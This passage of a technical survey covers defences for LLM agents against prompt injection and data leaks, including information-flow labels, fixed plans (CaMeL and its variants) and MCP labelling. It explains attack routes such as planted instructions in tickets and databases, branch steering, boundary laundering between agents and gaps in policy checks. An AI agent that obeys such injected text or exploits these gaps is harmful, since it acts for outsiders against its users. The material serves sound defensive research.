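The example also shows how much the protection depends on each tool's policy. The post's introduction describes the comment tool as blocked whenever the agent has untrusted text in its context, but the example's settings restrict the tool only on the basis of confidentiality. An untrusted instruction to post a misleading link would apparently succeed if the agent had not yet read anything private. The developer could also block the tool whenever the conversation contains untrusted text, but then an agent that reads strangers' issues directly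 could never reply to them.

By default, the framework hides untrusted results in variables, which avoids part of this problem. Microsoft turned that setting off in the example to show the policy check working alone. With the setting on, a quarantined model handles the text of the issue, and the main model never sees the stranger's instruction.

A developer can have the program ask a person for approval instead of refusing the action. The request shows the tool and the label that caused the problem, which is more than most approval screens show. The reviewer may still approve an unsafe request.

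Forgotten labels are another danger. According to the May post, the framework treats a tool without a label as trusted and public. In its documentation for the same feature, Microsoft instead gives the default for such a tool's output as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. That is true for integrity, because the output is treated as untrusted, but not for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that fetches customer records, the records count as public and the comment tool will accept them.

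### The security test

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the model. They paired each of the 97 ordinary tasks with every attack goal in the same simulated environment, and used the type of attack that had worked best against that model. The table gives the number of injections they judged genuine successes after checking by hand.

| Agent | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
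|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 0 |
| Basic agent whose model first removes tools the task doesn't need | 20 | not tested |
| Agent that hides untrusted results and can never open them | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Without policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the model could choose to open a variable and read the untrusted text in it. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded, even against the basic agent. The security in this test therefore comes from the labels and policies. The variables and the quarantined model mainly help the agent finish more tasks. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent when both had to obey the policies.

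The zeros depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with policy checks, and more against the two simpler agents. Costa and colleagues excluded these cases. In some, the agent requested the harmful call and AgentDojo wrongly scored the attack as a success, even though the program had refused the call. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as adding a calendar event with no other participants. The remaining attacks changed only what the agent told the user, for instance by making it praise a particular place to visit.

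Excluding the first group is plainly right. Excluding the third is more debatable, because a user who acts on a planted recommendation has been manipulated. FIDES does not try to prevent this, and it would also let through a falsified invoice total in a summary. It does keep such text labelled as untrusted, so an application could show the label to the user or block the text.

The result also assumes correct labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so the researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. If one attack was hidden in the body of an email, they labelled all email bodies untrusted. This tests whether the policies hold when the labels are right, but a company has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

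One banking task shows how too much data can be labelled as trusted. The user asked the agent to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted and hidden, but the amounts and dates were trusted. The model saw a large amount, considered it suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. This broke no rule, but whoever makes a payment chooses the amount, so in a real account that accepts money from strangers, an outsider could have influenced the decision.

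Labelling is even harder across business tools because text moves between them. In its work with GitHub, Microsoft labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted. That is reasonable if only employees write there. If an integration copies customers' reports into the repository, the label is wrong, and FIDES would let a customer steer the agent even while following its rules correctly.

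Later test results are more mixed. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested whether FIDES could detect when data from a particular source had reached a particular sink. On a benchmark designed for this question, it reports that FIDES had a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540, so about half of its alarms were correct and it caught just over half of the real flows. NeuroTaint, the detector that the paper proposes, scored above 0.92 on both measures.

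The low precision is unsurprising, since FIDES treats everything after an untrusted result as influenced by it. These false alarms create some extra work for the user but do not expose data. The low recall is more worrying, because a tracker this cautious should miss very little. Much of the data may have moved between tools without being labelled.

### Extending the checks to shell commands

FIDES can check a call to an email tool in advance because the tool's effects are known. Shell commands, which coding agents use to run programs on a computer, are harder to judge because a single command may start other programs that read, change and send many files.

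*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with FIDES, labels a command by watching what it does. It runs each command in an isolated environment and adds the labels of the files the command opens and the websites it contacts to the command's own label. It keeps any changes to files in a separate layer and applies them only after checking them against the policy. It has to check network requests before they leave, because nobody can take back data that a server has received.

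Suppose an agent compares a confidential design document with research papers from the web. FLOWSH lets it download and search the papers freely. But if a paper leads the agent to install an attacker's program and run it on the design document, FLOWSH intervenes when the program tries to change protected files or send the document's contents elsewhere. The same website may be safe to contact before the agent reads the document and unsafe afterwards, which a fixed list of permitted websites would not account for.

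No attack succeeded against FLOWSH in 19 test cases. Kim and colleagues let the attacker fully control the model's output after the injection, so the model's own resistance did not contribute to the result. In this respect, the test was harsher than AgentDojo. In separate tests, FLOWSH asked for approval 5 to 23 times less often than fixed restrictions that required approval for every action they could not guarantee was safe, but it completed somewhat fewer tasks than the most permissive of these restrictions.

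### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues developed this property in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016) to state what taint tracking protects. They found that question largely unexplored, although many taint-tracking systems were in use.

The property compares two possible states of a company's data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that differ only in their secrets. Let *g* stand for the combined effect of the tool calls that the agent made. Explicit secrecy requires that:

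if *d*₁ =ʟ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ʟ *g*(*d*₂)

Here =ʟ means that the public parts are identical. If the agent made the same calls in both situations, an observer who sees only public data would see the same result. No secret has been copied, summarised or otherwise passed directly into a public place.

But *g* is the same on both sides, whereas a real agent may choose different calls depending on what a secret file contains. Denning had already described this problem with a single line of code, which sets *b* to zero if *a* is zero. If *b* starts at some other value, anyone who looks at *b* afterwards knows whether *a* was zero, even if the program never changed *b*. Denning called this an implicit flow. Similarly, someone who can see which tools an agent calls may learn something about a confidential file without seeing any of its contents.

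A stronger property, non-interference, would also cover these leaks. Costa and colleagues rejected it because it would in effect forbid an agent from doing anything publicly visible once it had used a tool that might read a secret. Their compromise has precedents in web browsers and in TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for Android phones. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages. The gap is probably small for the attacks in this report, because those attacks copied text directly, and leaking a long password through an agent's choice of actions would be slow.

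The assumptions leave larger gaps. Costa and colleagues assume that the model, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's messages are trustworthy. RovoBlast, the attack in which a link filled in the user's chat box, breaks the last assumption, because the system would treat the attacker's text as trusted.

FIDES also treats an answer to the user as harmless by default and checks only tool calls. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in Copilot's answer, so a check on tool calls alone would have missed it. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can move the check to cover answers too. Microsoft suggests treating any link to a site that isn't on an approved list as a public channel, which would bring such images under the confidentiality policy.

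### Labels on individual records

If a system labels only the conversation as a whole, it cannot distinguish a reply that reveals a secret from a harmless one written after the agent has read the secret. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) presents FlowSeal, which tries to make this distinction by tracking individual records. FlowSeal protects the private data in a personal assistant's email and documents, and the same approach could apply to a customer's file or an employee's salary.

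Before the agent starts work, FlowSeal registers each sensitive record with its owner, its category, its text and the people who may receive it. A user can enter these details, or software can take them from existing sources such as a document's access list. Whenever the agent reads something, ordinary code compares it with the registered records and notes which ones the agent has seen. A summary of two records inherits the restrictions of both, so the agent needs authorisation for both before sharing it.

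The same code intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It lets the agent write to people the owner has approved, but not to people the owner has banned. For anyone else, it sends the proposed text and the relevant records to a separate model, which checks only whether the text reveals anything from the records. This content checker does not see the conversation, so the person asking for the data cannot argue with it directly. If the checker blocks the text, the agent can ask the owner for consent.

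FlowSeal therefore makes the decision depend on a model's judgement again, though in a much narrower role. Shim and colleagues prove that protected data cannot reach an unauthorised person unless the checker wrongly approves it. Code guarantees that the check runs, but not that its answer is right. The checker is weakest when information has been rephrased.

In their tests, between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items leaked, depending on the attack. Against one kind of manipulative request, the leak rate was 0.5%, compared with 52.2% for an agent that relied on detailed privacy instructions in its prompt. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, no sensitive items leaked, while 34.7% leaked under another model-based defence.

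Further tests show how much the design depends on the checker. With the checker working, the agent completed 72.4% of its harmless tasks. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown person, leaks stayed low at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of those tasks. When the replacement approved everything, the agent completed 79.4% of them and leaked 24.9% of the sensitive items.

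FlowSeal also withheld data that it should have shared. In tests where the owner would agree if asked, it delivered 32.7% of the requested items, while the four prompt-based defences in that comparison delivered between 61% and 86%. The agent often failed to ask for consent. A support desk that has to send customers their own records would quickly notice this shortfall.

Shim and colleagues write that FIDES relies on the model to enforce its policies, but Costa and colleagues describe ordinary code that checks the labels before every call. FIDES and FlowSeal differ more in what they protect against. FlowSeal assumes that the person asking for data may be manipulative, but it doesn't address prompt injection and has no integrity labels. It could keep a salary out of an email to a stranger, but it would not stop a stranger's ticket from making an agent delete a file.

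## The case for fixing the plan before outside data is read

A stranger's ticket can make an agent delete a file only if the agent decides what to do after reading the ticket. In some designs, the agent instead plans its steps from the user's request alone, and text that arrives later can fill in details of those steps but cannot add new ones. Like labels, this protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

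### Two models with different jobs

FIDES took its quarantined model, which reads outside text but has no tools, from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). That proposal pairs it with a privileged model, which takes the user's requests and can use tools but is never given outside text. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and stores the results in variables that the privileged model can refer to only by name.

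Willison's one exception lets the controller show the privileged model an answer from the quarantined model if ordinary code can confirm that the answer belongs to a fixed set of categories. The yes-or-no answers in FIDES rely on the same idea.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The pattern also trusts whatever the user types, so it fails if somebody tricks the user into pasting outside text into the chat.

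Another weakness, identified two years later, is that the pattern protects the choice of tools but not the data passed to them. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and injected text in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model will then send the document there without seeing the address.

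### How CaMeL works

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL extends his pattern in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in restricted Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program, making the tool calls and querying the quarantined model when the program needs something extracted from a text.

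The interpreter also tags every value with capabilities, which work much like the labels in FIDES. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. "Sources" record where a value came from, and "Readers" list who may see it. The readers of a calendar event, for example, might be the user and the people invited. The interpreter tracks which values the program used to produce others, so an address taken from an email still counts as coming from that email.

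Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function. The function receives the requested call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. For example, a policy for changing a password can deny the call unless the new password came from the user.

Using separate models for planning and reading also helps privacy. Planning needs a capable model, which a company will often rent from an outside provider, but that provider sees only the user's request, not the emails or files. Willison notes that a smaller model could read those, perhaps on the user's own computer.

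### Sending the meeting notes

Suppose a user asks the agent to "send the meeting notes to the colleague named in them". The privileged model might write this plan:

```
notes   = find_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the colleague's email address", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=notes)
```

It writes all three lines before anyone opens the notes. When the interpreter runs them, it tags `notes` with the file's source and the people who may read it. It tags `address` as coming from the notes through the quarantined model.

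Suppose an outsider has added text to the notes. The quarantined model reads that text, so the text can affect the value of `address`. It cannot add a fourth line that searches the mailbox or deletes the file, because the program is already complete and the quarantined model has no tools.

The notes could still go to a stranger if the address is wrong, so the company needs a policy on the recipient. The policy could allow the email only if the recipient already has access to the notes. The interpreter would then refuse to send them to an outsider, or ask the user first. Injected text could still change the recipient from one permitted colleague to another.

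A stricter policy could require the address to come from a trusted source. But the user asked the agent to take the address from the notes, so this policy would also stop a run where nobody had tampered with them, or at least interrupt it with a request for approval. The user's instruction lets anyone who can edit the notes choose the recipient, and fixing the order of the steps does not change that.

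### Control-flow integrity

Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as a program, written in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order. The program may use what the tools return, but it must specify the agent's response to each possible result. A fixed plan protects what they call control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can only follow a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

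Control-flow integrity does not restrict the values that go into the calls. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore call an agent "CaMeL-secure" under a set of policies if it has control-flow integrity and the system enforces those policies on every tool call. With no policies, the two properties are the same. In the meeting-notes example, control-flow integrity rules out the fourth line, but a policy is needed to prevent the wrong address.

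A fixed plan stops most attacks in standard tests even without policies. On MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL without policies cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining successes all came from text passed from one agent to another. However, AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to make the agent do something extra, which is exactly what a fixed plan prevents.

### Steering between branches

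A plan often has to cover more than one situation. A support agent's plan might close a ticket if the customer reports that the problem is solved, and otherwise assign it to an engineer. The customer's message then determines which action the agent takes. That influence is intended and harmless here, but it would matter more if one of the branches issued a refund.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) named the malicious use of this choice "branch steering". The attacker's text only has to make a condition in the plan appear true or false, and need not contain an instruction. Outside data can therefore determine which of the plan's branches runs but cannot add one. Control-flow integrity permits this, though the stricter property of non-interference would not.

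Foerster and colleagues studied computer-use agents, which operate a computer by clicking and typing. These agents' plans need many branches because the planning model cannot see the screen and has to prepare for whatever might be on it. In one demonstration, the plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, and an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click through to an attacker's website.

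Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that fixing the plan in advance made almost no difference to branch steering attacks. Across 74 attack set-ups, the attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA, the version of CaMeL that Foerster and colleagues had adapted for screens.

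CaMeL as a whole might not do as badly as that in a company's issue tracker. Foerster and colleagues left out its policies because a click has no fixed meaning. The same click may open a preview or submit a payment. A call to send an email, by contrast, has a clear meaning and a named recipient, so a policy can check it. Zingrillo and colleagues propose restrictions on such calls and say that both CaMeL and FIDES can enforce them if somebody writes the right policies.

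The COBRA defence sets separate limits for each branch before the agent reads anything from outside. The planning model states which websites and tools a branch may use and which values it may send, and ordinary programs check the agent's web requests and MCP calls against those limits. If the plan needs an important value that only untrusted text could supply, such as a delivery address, COBRA is designed to ask the user for it, and it did so in 20 of 22 such cases.

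None of the 199 attacks in the full benchmark succeeded against COBRA, and COBRA wrongly blocked something in four of 138 harmless runs. The team built the benchmark around the protections COBRA offers, so other attacks may expose weaknesses that the benchmark misses. The limits depend on how a model interprets the user's request. When the researchers compared the generated limits with ones they had written by hand, 28 of 30 sets gave the right decisions, one was too strict and one would have allowed an unauthorised action.

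Branches also cause a subtler problem inside CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a plan sets a value to "not urgent" and changes it to "urgent" if a ticket says so. If the ticket does not say so, the interpreter never runs the second assignment, and the value can keep its trusted tag even though the ticket's author determined it. Policy checks that rely on the tags can therefore give the wrong result, even though the steps stay within the plan. This is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described in 1976. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit Garby, Gordon and Sands with finding the gap, and acknowledge that their extension of CaMeL inherits it.

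### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL and FIDES both hide outside text from the planning model, but CaMeL writes the whole program at the start, while FIDES chooses one tool call at a time and can change the plan along the way.

CaMeL's planning model writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs a description of the output's format in advance. An ordinary agent can look at a list of tickets and work out where the customer's name is, but for CaMeL somebody has to document that beforehand. Peters-Gill and colleagues added such descriptions to every tool in their tests, and they regard this as a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools.

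CaMeL's plans for office tools are fairly short. Foerster and colleagues counted an average of 52 lines, five tool calls and four branches in its plans for AgentDojo. Their plans for operating a graphical interface averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that did not run. CaMeL is much better suited to an issue tracker with well-documented tools than to a website it has to click through.

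The designs differ most when the next step depends on what a ticket says. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer would complete it whatever the data contain. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of all sequences that complete the task when the company's data are *d*, and let *D* be the set of possible states of the data. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

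⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*

Forwarding the latest ticket to a colleague is a data-independent task if the agent can do it without reading the ticket. "Do what the ticket asks" is data-dependent, because one ticket may require a password reset and another a change to an invoice.

CaMeL can handle such a request only if its plan already has a branch for what the ticket turns out to need. If the ticket shows that the agent should consult a database that the plan doesn't call, the agent cannot add the call. Peters-Gill and colleagues attributed most of CaMeL's failed tasks to this inability to change the plan.

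FIDES can read the ticket and then choose any tool, but reading the ticket makes its conversation untrusted, so a policy may block the action the ticket calls for. FIDES may plan the password reset but need someone's approval to carry it out, whereas CaMeL may be unable to plan it. FIDES can still take harmless steps that nobody anticipated, such as looking up more information.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) offer a way around this for FIDES, which most of them helped build. Their agent can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text before reading it. If an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential action, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But the user then has to judge the whole email at once, and if they miss an injected instruction, the agent will treat that instruction as trusted too.

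Someone has to write the policies in either design. CaMeL's policies are Python functions for particular tools, and Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 for AgentDojo's state-changing tools. The paper that introduced CaMeL acknowledges that users must specify and maintain such policies. Willison finds this worrying because he struggles with security settings even after two decades in the field. Kolluri and colleagues argue that FIDES's two basic policies, one for integrity and one for confidentiality, are enough for most practical purposes. A developer still has to decide which policy applies to each tool and label the data correctly.

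### Checking the plan before it runs

A program can also inspect a complete plan before the agent does anything. CaMeL checks its policies against each tool call only as it comes up. If the last step of a long plan breaks a rule, the agent has already spent time and money on the earlier steps and may have changed records.

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built as an extension to CaMeL, checks the whole plan first. It converts the plan into a diagram of every route the program could take, and marks which tools each route calls and which of their arguments come from untrusted sources. A standard verification program then tests the diagram against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and in what order. One rule for a security team's agent is:

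AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve_ticket ∨ escalate_ticket))

AG means "at every point on every route", and AF means "at some later point, whichever route the program takes". The rule requires that whenever the agent creates an incident ticket, it eventually resolves the ticket or passes it to a specialist team. A policy that checks one call at a time cannot naturally express this, because no single call breaks the rule.

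If a plan fails the check, CaMeLoT shows the planning model a path through it that breaks the rule and prompts it for a corrected plan. No outside text has arrived yet, so an attacker cannot influence the correction. The check also covers both branches of every condition, so a rule about the order of steps holds whichever branch an outsider's text later selects. However, the check cannot verify that the agent took the right branch.

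The check cannot use facts that emerge only when the plan runs. If a company requires email recipients to come from a trusted source, CaMeLoT would reject the meeting-notes plan immediately, because the address comes from the quarantined model. If the company requires the recipient to be one of the file's readers, CaMeLoT cannot apply the rule because nobody has looked up the readers yet, so CaMeL has to check it later.

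Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in this way. They then ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on the 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks. In 22 tasks, the plan did not do what the user wanted under either system. The systems agreed on whether to allow the plan in 59 of the other 75. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked a plan over something known only at run time, such as who could read a file. CaMeLoT also blocked some plans that CaMeL allowed. It treats a source as untrusted whenever the source's status is uncertain, which is safe but can stop legitimate work.

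In a separate test, the team took a sound plan for handling a security alert and wrote seven unsafe versions, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows that the new rules work but doesn't measure how often real plans would break them.

### Letting a subagent keep some tools

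Other researchers accept the separation between planning and reading but regard a fully fixed plan as too rigid. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a main agent sends out workers that read outside data in isolation. Workers can return only values in a prescribed format, which ordinary code checks. The main agent sees those values before deciding what to do next. This lets it adapt but also gives outside data some influence over later steps. With isolation alone, 2.19% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and further checks, some made by models, reduced this to 0.78%.

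*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) relaxes a different restriction, the rule in Willison's pattern and in CaMeL that a model that reads outside text has no tools. Zhou and colleagues let the model keep the tools that are still safe to use given what it has read.

In a system called ELBA, the agent writes its actions as programs in Haskell, a language that checks a program's types before running it. Types usually distinguish kinds of data, such as numbers and text, but in Haskell they can also limit what a program may do. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may add only records from a particular database. The function that adds a record accepts only a "trusted" record, and only the function that queries the database can produce one. If the agent writes a program that adds a made-up entry, the program fails the type check and doesn't run.

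The agent's program can start a subagent and give it the data it has just fetched. The subagent writes its own program, which has to pass the same check, so the system can plan in stages without having to foresee everything. An existing Haskell library keeps a running label for each part of the work. When a subagent reads a web page, its label drops to the page's trust level, and after that the subagent can use only tools that accept that level.

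For example, a subagent could read an untrusted page and draft a chat message about it. The subagent returns the draft as a labelled value, which the main agent does not read. The main agent passes the draft to the messaging tool, which checks the label against the recipient and the content. The main agent's label does not change, so it can continue with work that requires trust.

Zhou and colleagues prove that adding agents in this way does not weaken the language's guarantees. If the type system prevents ordinary programs from producing a pattern of tool calls, it also prevents programs containing agents from producing it, provided that each piece of generated code passes the check before it runs. The proof replaces every call to an agent with an ordinary program that queries a model, checks the answer and runs it, then shows, working up from the most deeply nested calls, that both versions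 make the same tool calls. The result holds whatever the model writes. The theorem does not show that the company chose the right policy or labelled its data correctly.

The team tested ELBA on AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace with four recent models. None of the standard attacks worked even with the policies switched off, so they could not show whether the policies helped. To test the worst case, the researchers removed a subagent's real task whenever it received text containing an attack, leaving only the attacker's instructions. Between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded without the policies, depending on the model, and none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with them.

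AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 29 of those 2,940 runs as successful attacks. The researchers reviewed them by hand and found that the agent had only opened a fixed web address, which revealed nothing. With its policies on, ELBA completed between eight and ten of the 21 ordinary Slack tasks, compared with four to six for CaMeL.

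## Do labels survive the passage between tools, agents and sessions?

FIDES and CaMeL label data inside the program that runs one agent. In the published chains, text also moves between business programs, and it can move to another agent or into a memory that a later session reads. If the label doesn't move with the text, the next program has no reliable way to identify where the text came from and may treat text from an outsider as if it came from a colleague.

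### Labels in MCP messages

MCP had no agreed way to send integrity or confidentiality labels when Microsoft published a prototype for doing so in June 2026. The prototype uses the extra metadata that MCP lets programs attach to their messages. A server puts labels in the metadata of each tool result, and the agent's host combines them with the conversation's existing label and attaches the combined label to the next tool call. A host that doesn't support labels ignores the metadata and works as before, without the protection.

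A label can cover a whole message or a single field. In Microsoft's example, an agent that has read untrusted text wants to post in a Teams channel. The request as a whole is labeled untrusted, but the text of the post has its own label, which names the two people who may read it. The server also publishes a policy for the tool, which allows the post if nothing untrusted has influenced the request. Otherwise, the policy allows the post only if all the channel's current members may already read the text. If some members may not, the program lists them and asks the user whether to post.

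For servers that send no labels, Microsoft released an open-source gateway that adds them between the server and the host. For each tool, someone has to describe the output format, write a function that works out a result's labels, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft has done this for some tools in its Work IQ servers, which connect agents to mail and Teams. *PrISM* (2026), an undergraduate thesis from Princeton, tracks integrity in a similar go-between for MCP. This cut the worst-case attack success rate on InjecAgent, a collection of test attacks, from 67.75% to 0.13%, but also reduced what the agent could do on its own.

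Configuring every tool is a lot of work for a company with dozens of connectors, so Microsoft suggests that a host could treat results from "open-world" tools as untrusted and results from tools that need a login as private. MCP servers can already mark a tool as open-world, meaning that it deals with outside sources such as the web. But an issue tracker looks like a closed internal system, so its maker might not mark it as open-world. A customer's complaint copied into it could then not be labeled untrusted.

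### The labels GitHub sends

In June, GitHub's MCP server was the only one that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, described as sending labels itself. Microsoft hoped that more servers would do the same. Microsoft says the server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. A developer has to switch the labels on.

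The documentation for the server's labelling code, on pkg.go.dev, gives a stricter rule for issues. Their text is untrusted even in a private repository, because an attacker may control it. Committed files in a private repository are trusted, since only collaborators can add them. This documentation is probably the better guide to what the server does, because it describes the code itself.

The same documentation classifies the logs of automated jobs as untrusted because they repeat text from proposed changes and downloaded software. A search that returns issues from several repositories gets one label for the whole list, which is private if any of the repositories is private. Once the issues are together in the conversation, the agent can copy any of them anywhere, so a separate "public" label on one issue would give false assurance.

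A label has no effect unless the host acts on it. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for acting on labels from selected tools of GitHub's MCP server. In June it did not yet support labels from other MCP servers, so this protection would not have covered an attack that came through Jira.

GitHub also has a filter for agents that run automated jobs in a repository. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter ranks content by the author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has accepted it. The agent receives only content at or above a level the maintainer chooses. The "approved" level covers everything written by owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories. GitHub Next plans to extend these controls to Jira and Slack. Each new source will need its own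 labelling component, because the component that compares labels has no information about what they mean.

### A customer's email in a private tracker

GitHub's rules conflict when an employee copies a customer's report into an issue in a private repository. The issue is trusted according to Microsoft's account but untrusted according to the code's documentation, and the filter for automated jobs approves it. The writer sets that the FIDES researchers proposed show which result is right.

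Suppose a customer, C, emails the support desk. A support employee, S, copies the email into a private tracker that S and a developer, D, can edit. If the tracker labels the issue according to where it is stored, the label lists everyone who can write there:

{S, D}

If the label follows the text, it starts as {C} at the support desk and gains the people who can change the text later:

{C} ∪ {S, D} = {C, S, D}

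Suppose company policy lets the agent change code only if employees alone could have influenced the request. The issue passes this check with the first label and fails it with the second. Only the second label is correct, because copying the email did not change who wrote it.

Where an issue is stored is a reasonable guide to who may read it, because the tracker enforces its own access list. But people and integrations paste in material from elsewhere, so the location is a poor guide to who wrote the text.

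The author field can mislead too. GitHub (2025) added a "lockdown mode" to its MCP server. In public repositories, this mode shows the agent only content from collaborators who can change the code, so it blocks issues that strangers open directly. But a filter like this would let a stranger's report through if an integration filed it under an employee's name, as the link between Zendesk and Jira usually does.

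The support desk therefore has to attach the label, because it is the last system with a reliable record that the email came from outside. Every later integration has to copy the label along with the text. JetBrains' import from Zendesk already preserves the customer's name, which a host could turn into such a label.

A person can also decide to trust an outsider's text. Under GitHub Next's filter, a maintainer can raise an issue to the approved level by adding a label or a thumbs-up. The maintainer then vouches for all of the text, including anything the web page does not display, as in the Azure DevOps attack.

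Tracking can fail when a tool has no label. According to Microsoft's announcement, Agent Framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted, so the customer's email would count as trusted after passing through an unlabelled Jira connector. Microsoft asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

### From one agent to another

Companies also divide work among agents. An orchestrator takes the user's request, passes parts of it to specialised agents and combines their answers. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system may not be secure even if CaMeL protects every agent in it.

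Their demonstration used three agents running on GPT-5.2. An orchestrator directed the other two, one of which could query a database and the other send emails and Slack messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The user then asked for a summary of the job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack.

The attack did not change the database agent's or the orchestrator's plan, because their planning models never read the query's results. But the orchestrator's plan was to send the notification agent a message that included the summary, and the notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planning model read the planted text as part of that request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

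Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". CaMeL treats the user's words as trusted, and the notification agent's user was another agent. In the ServiceNow attack, too, a more powerful agent received its task from the platform rather than directly from the attacker's ticket.

Current products pass on instructions in a similar way. In Claude Code, an agent can hand part of a task to a helper agent. Fei, Fei and colleagues examined 78 records of such helpers in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) and report that a helper's first request is a prompt written by the parent agent and delivered in the user's role.

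The weakness is general. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if a system has two or more agents, and at least one of their tools returns untrusted data, protecting each agent separately cannot guarantee control-flow integrity for the whole. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible in two ways:

- For any tool an agent has, some request will make the agent call it and report the result.
- For any two tools, some request will make the agent call the first and use its result in a call to the second. Other agents count as tools here.

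When an agent reads untrusted data, that data can end up in its own instructions or another agent's. If the agent directs another agent, some request will lead it to put the data in that agent's instructions. If it has only a parent agent, it can return the data to the parent, which can include it in a second request to the same agent.

Most systems whose agents send each other free text probably meet this assumption. The proof shows only that some requests open the gap. In another set-up, the attack needed a database agent to make an extra query to a private database. Applying CaMeL to that agent was enough to stop the attack in all five trials.

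### Separate channels for instructions and data

The repair that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. In the applicant example, the difference looks roughly like this:

```
# One channel: the summary becomes part of the instruction
notify("Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)

# Two channels: the instruction contains no outside text
notify("Send the summary to Julie on Slack",
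       variables = {"summary": summary})
```

The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction. It can refer to the variable by name, and the interpreter supplies the contents when the plan runs. The interpreter also checks that no tool's output affects the instruction, so the sending agent cannot put the summary in the instruction by mistake.

Each variable keeps a record of where its contents came from and who may read them. If a company forbids sending applicant data outside the company, the rule still applies after the data has passed through three agents.

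To test the repair, the team built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. It divides the tools in each simulated workplace among two to four specialised agents and adds an orchestrator. The office tools, for example, go to an email agent, a calendar agent and a file agent. Dividing the tools did not make the ordinary work harder, as models without CaMeL completed 71.7% of the tasks on average, compared with 71.0% on the original. The table gives the attack success rates over 949 attacked tasks per model:

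| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

About nine successful attacks through the gap between agents account for the difference between the last two columns. The benchmark's attacks were not written for that gap, so 0.2% is a poor guide to how often an attacker who targets it would succeed. The proof and the applicant demonstration are better reasons to adopt the repair than the small improvement in the average.

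Multi-CaMeL covers trees of agents in which each agent has one parent and agents communicate only through calls and replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave to future work systems whose agents communicate as equals or share a memory. CaMeL can also miss implicit flows, so an instruction could depend on untrusted data without the interpreter detecting it.

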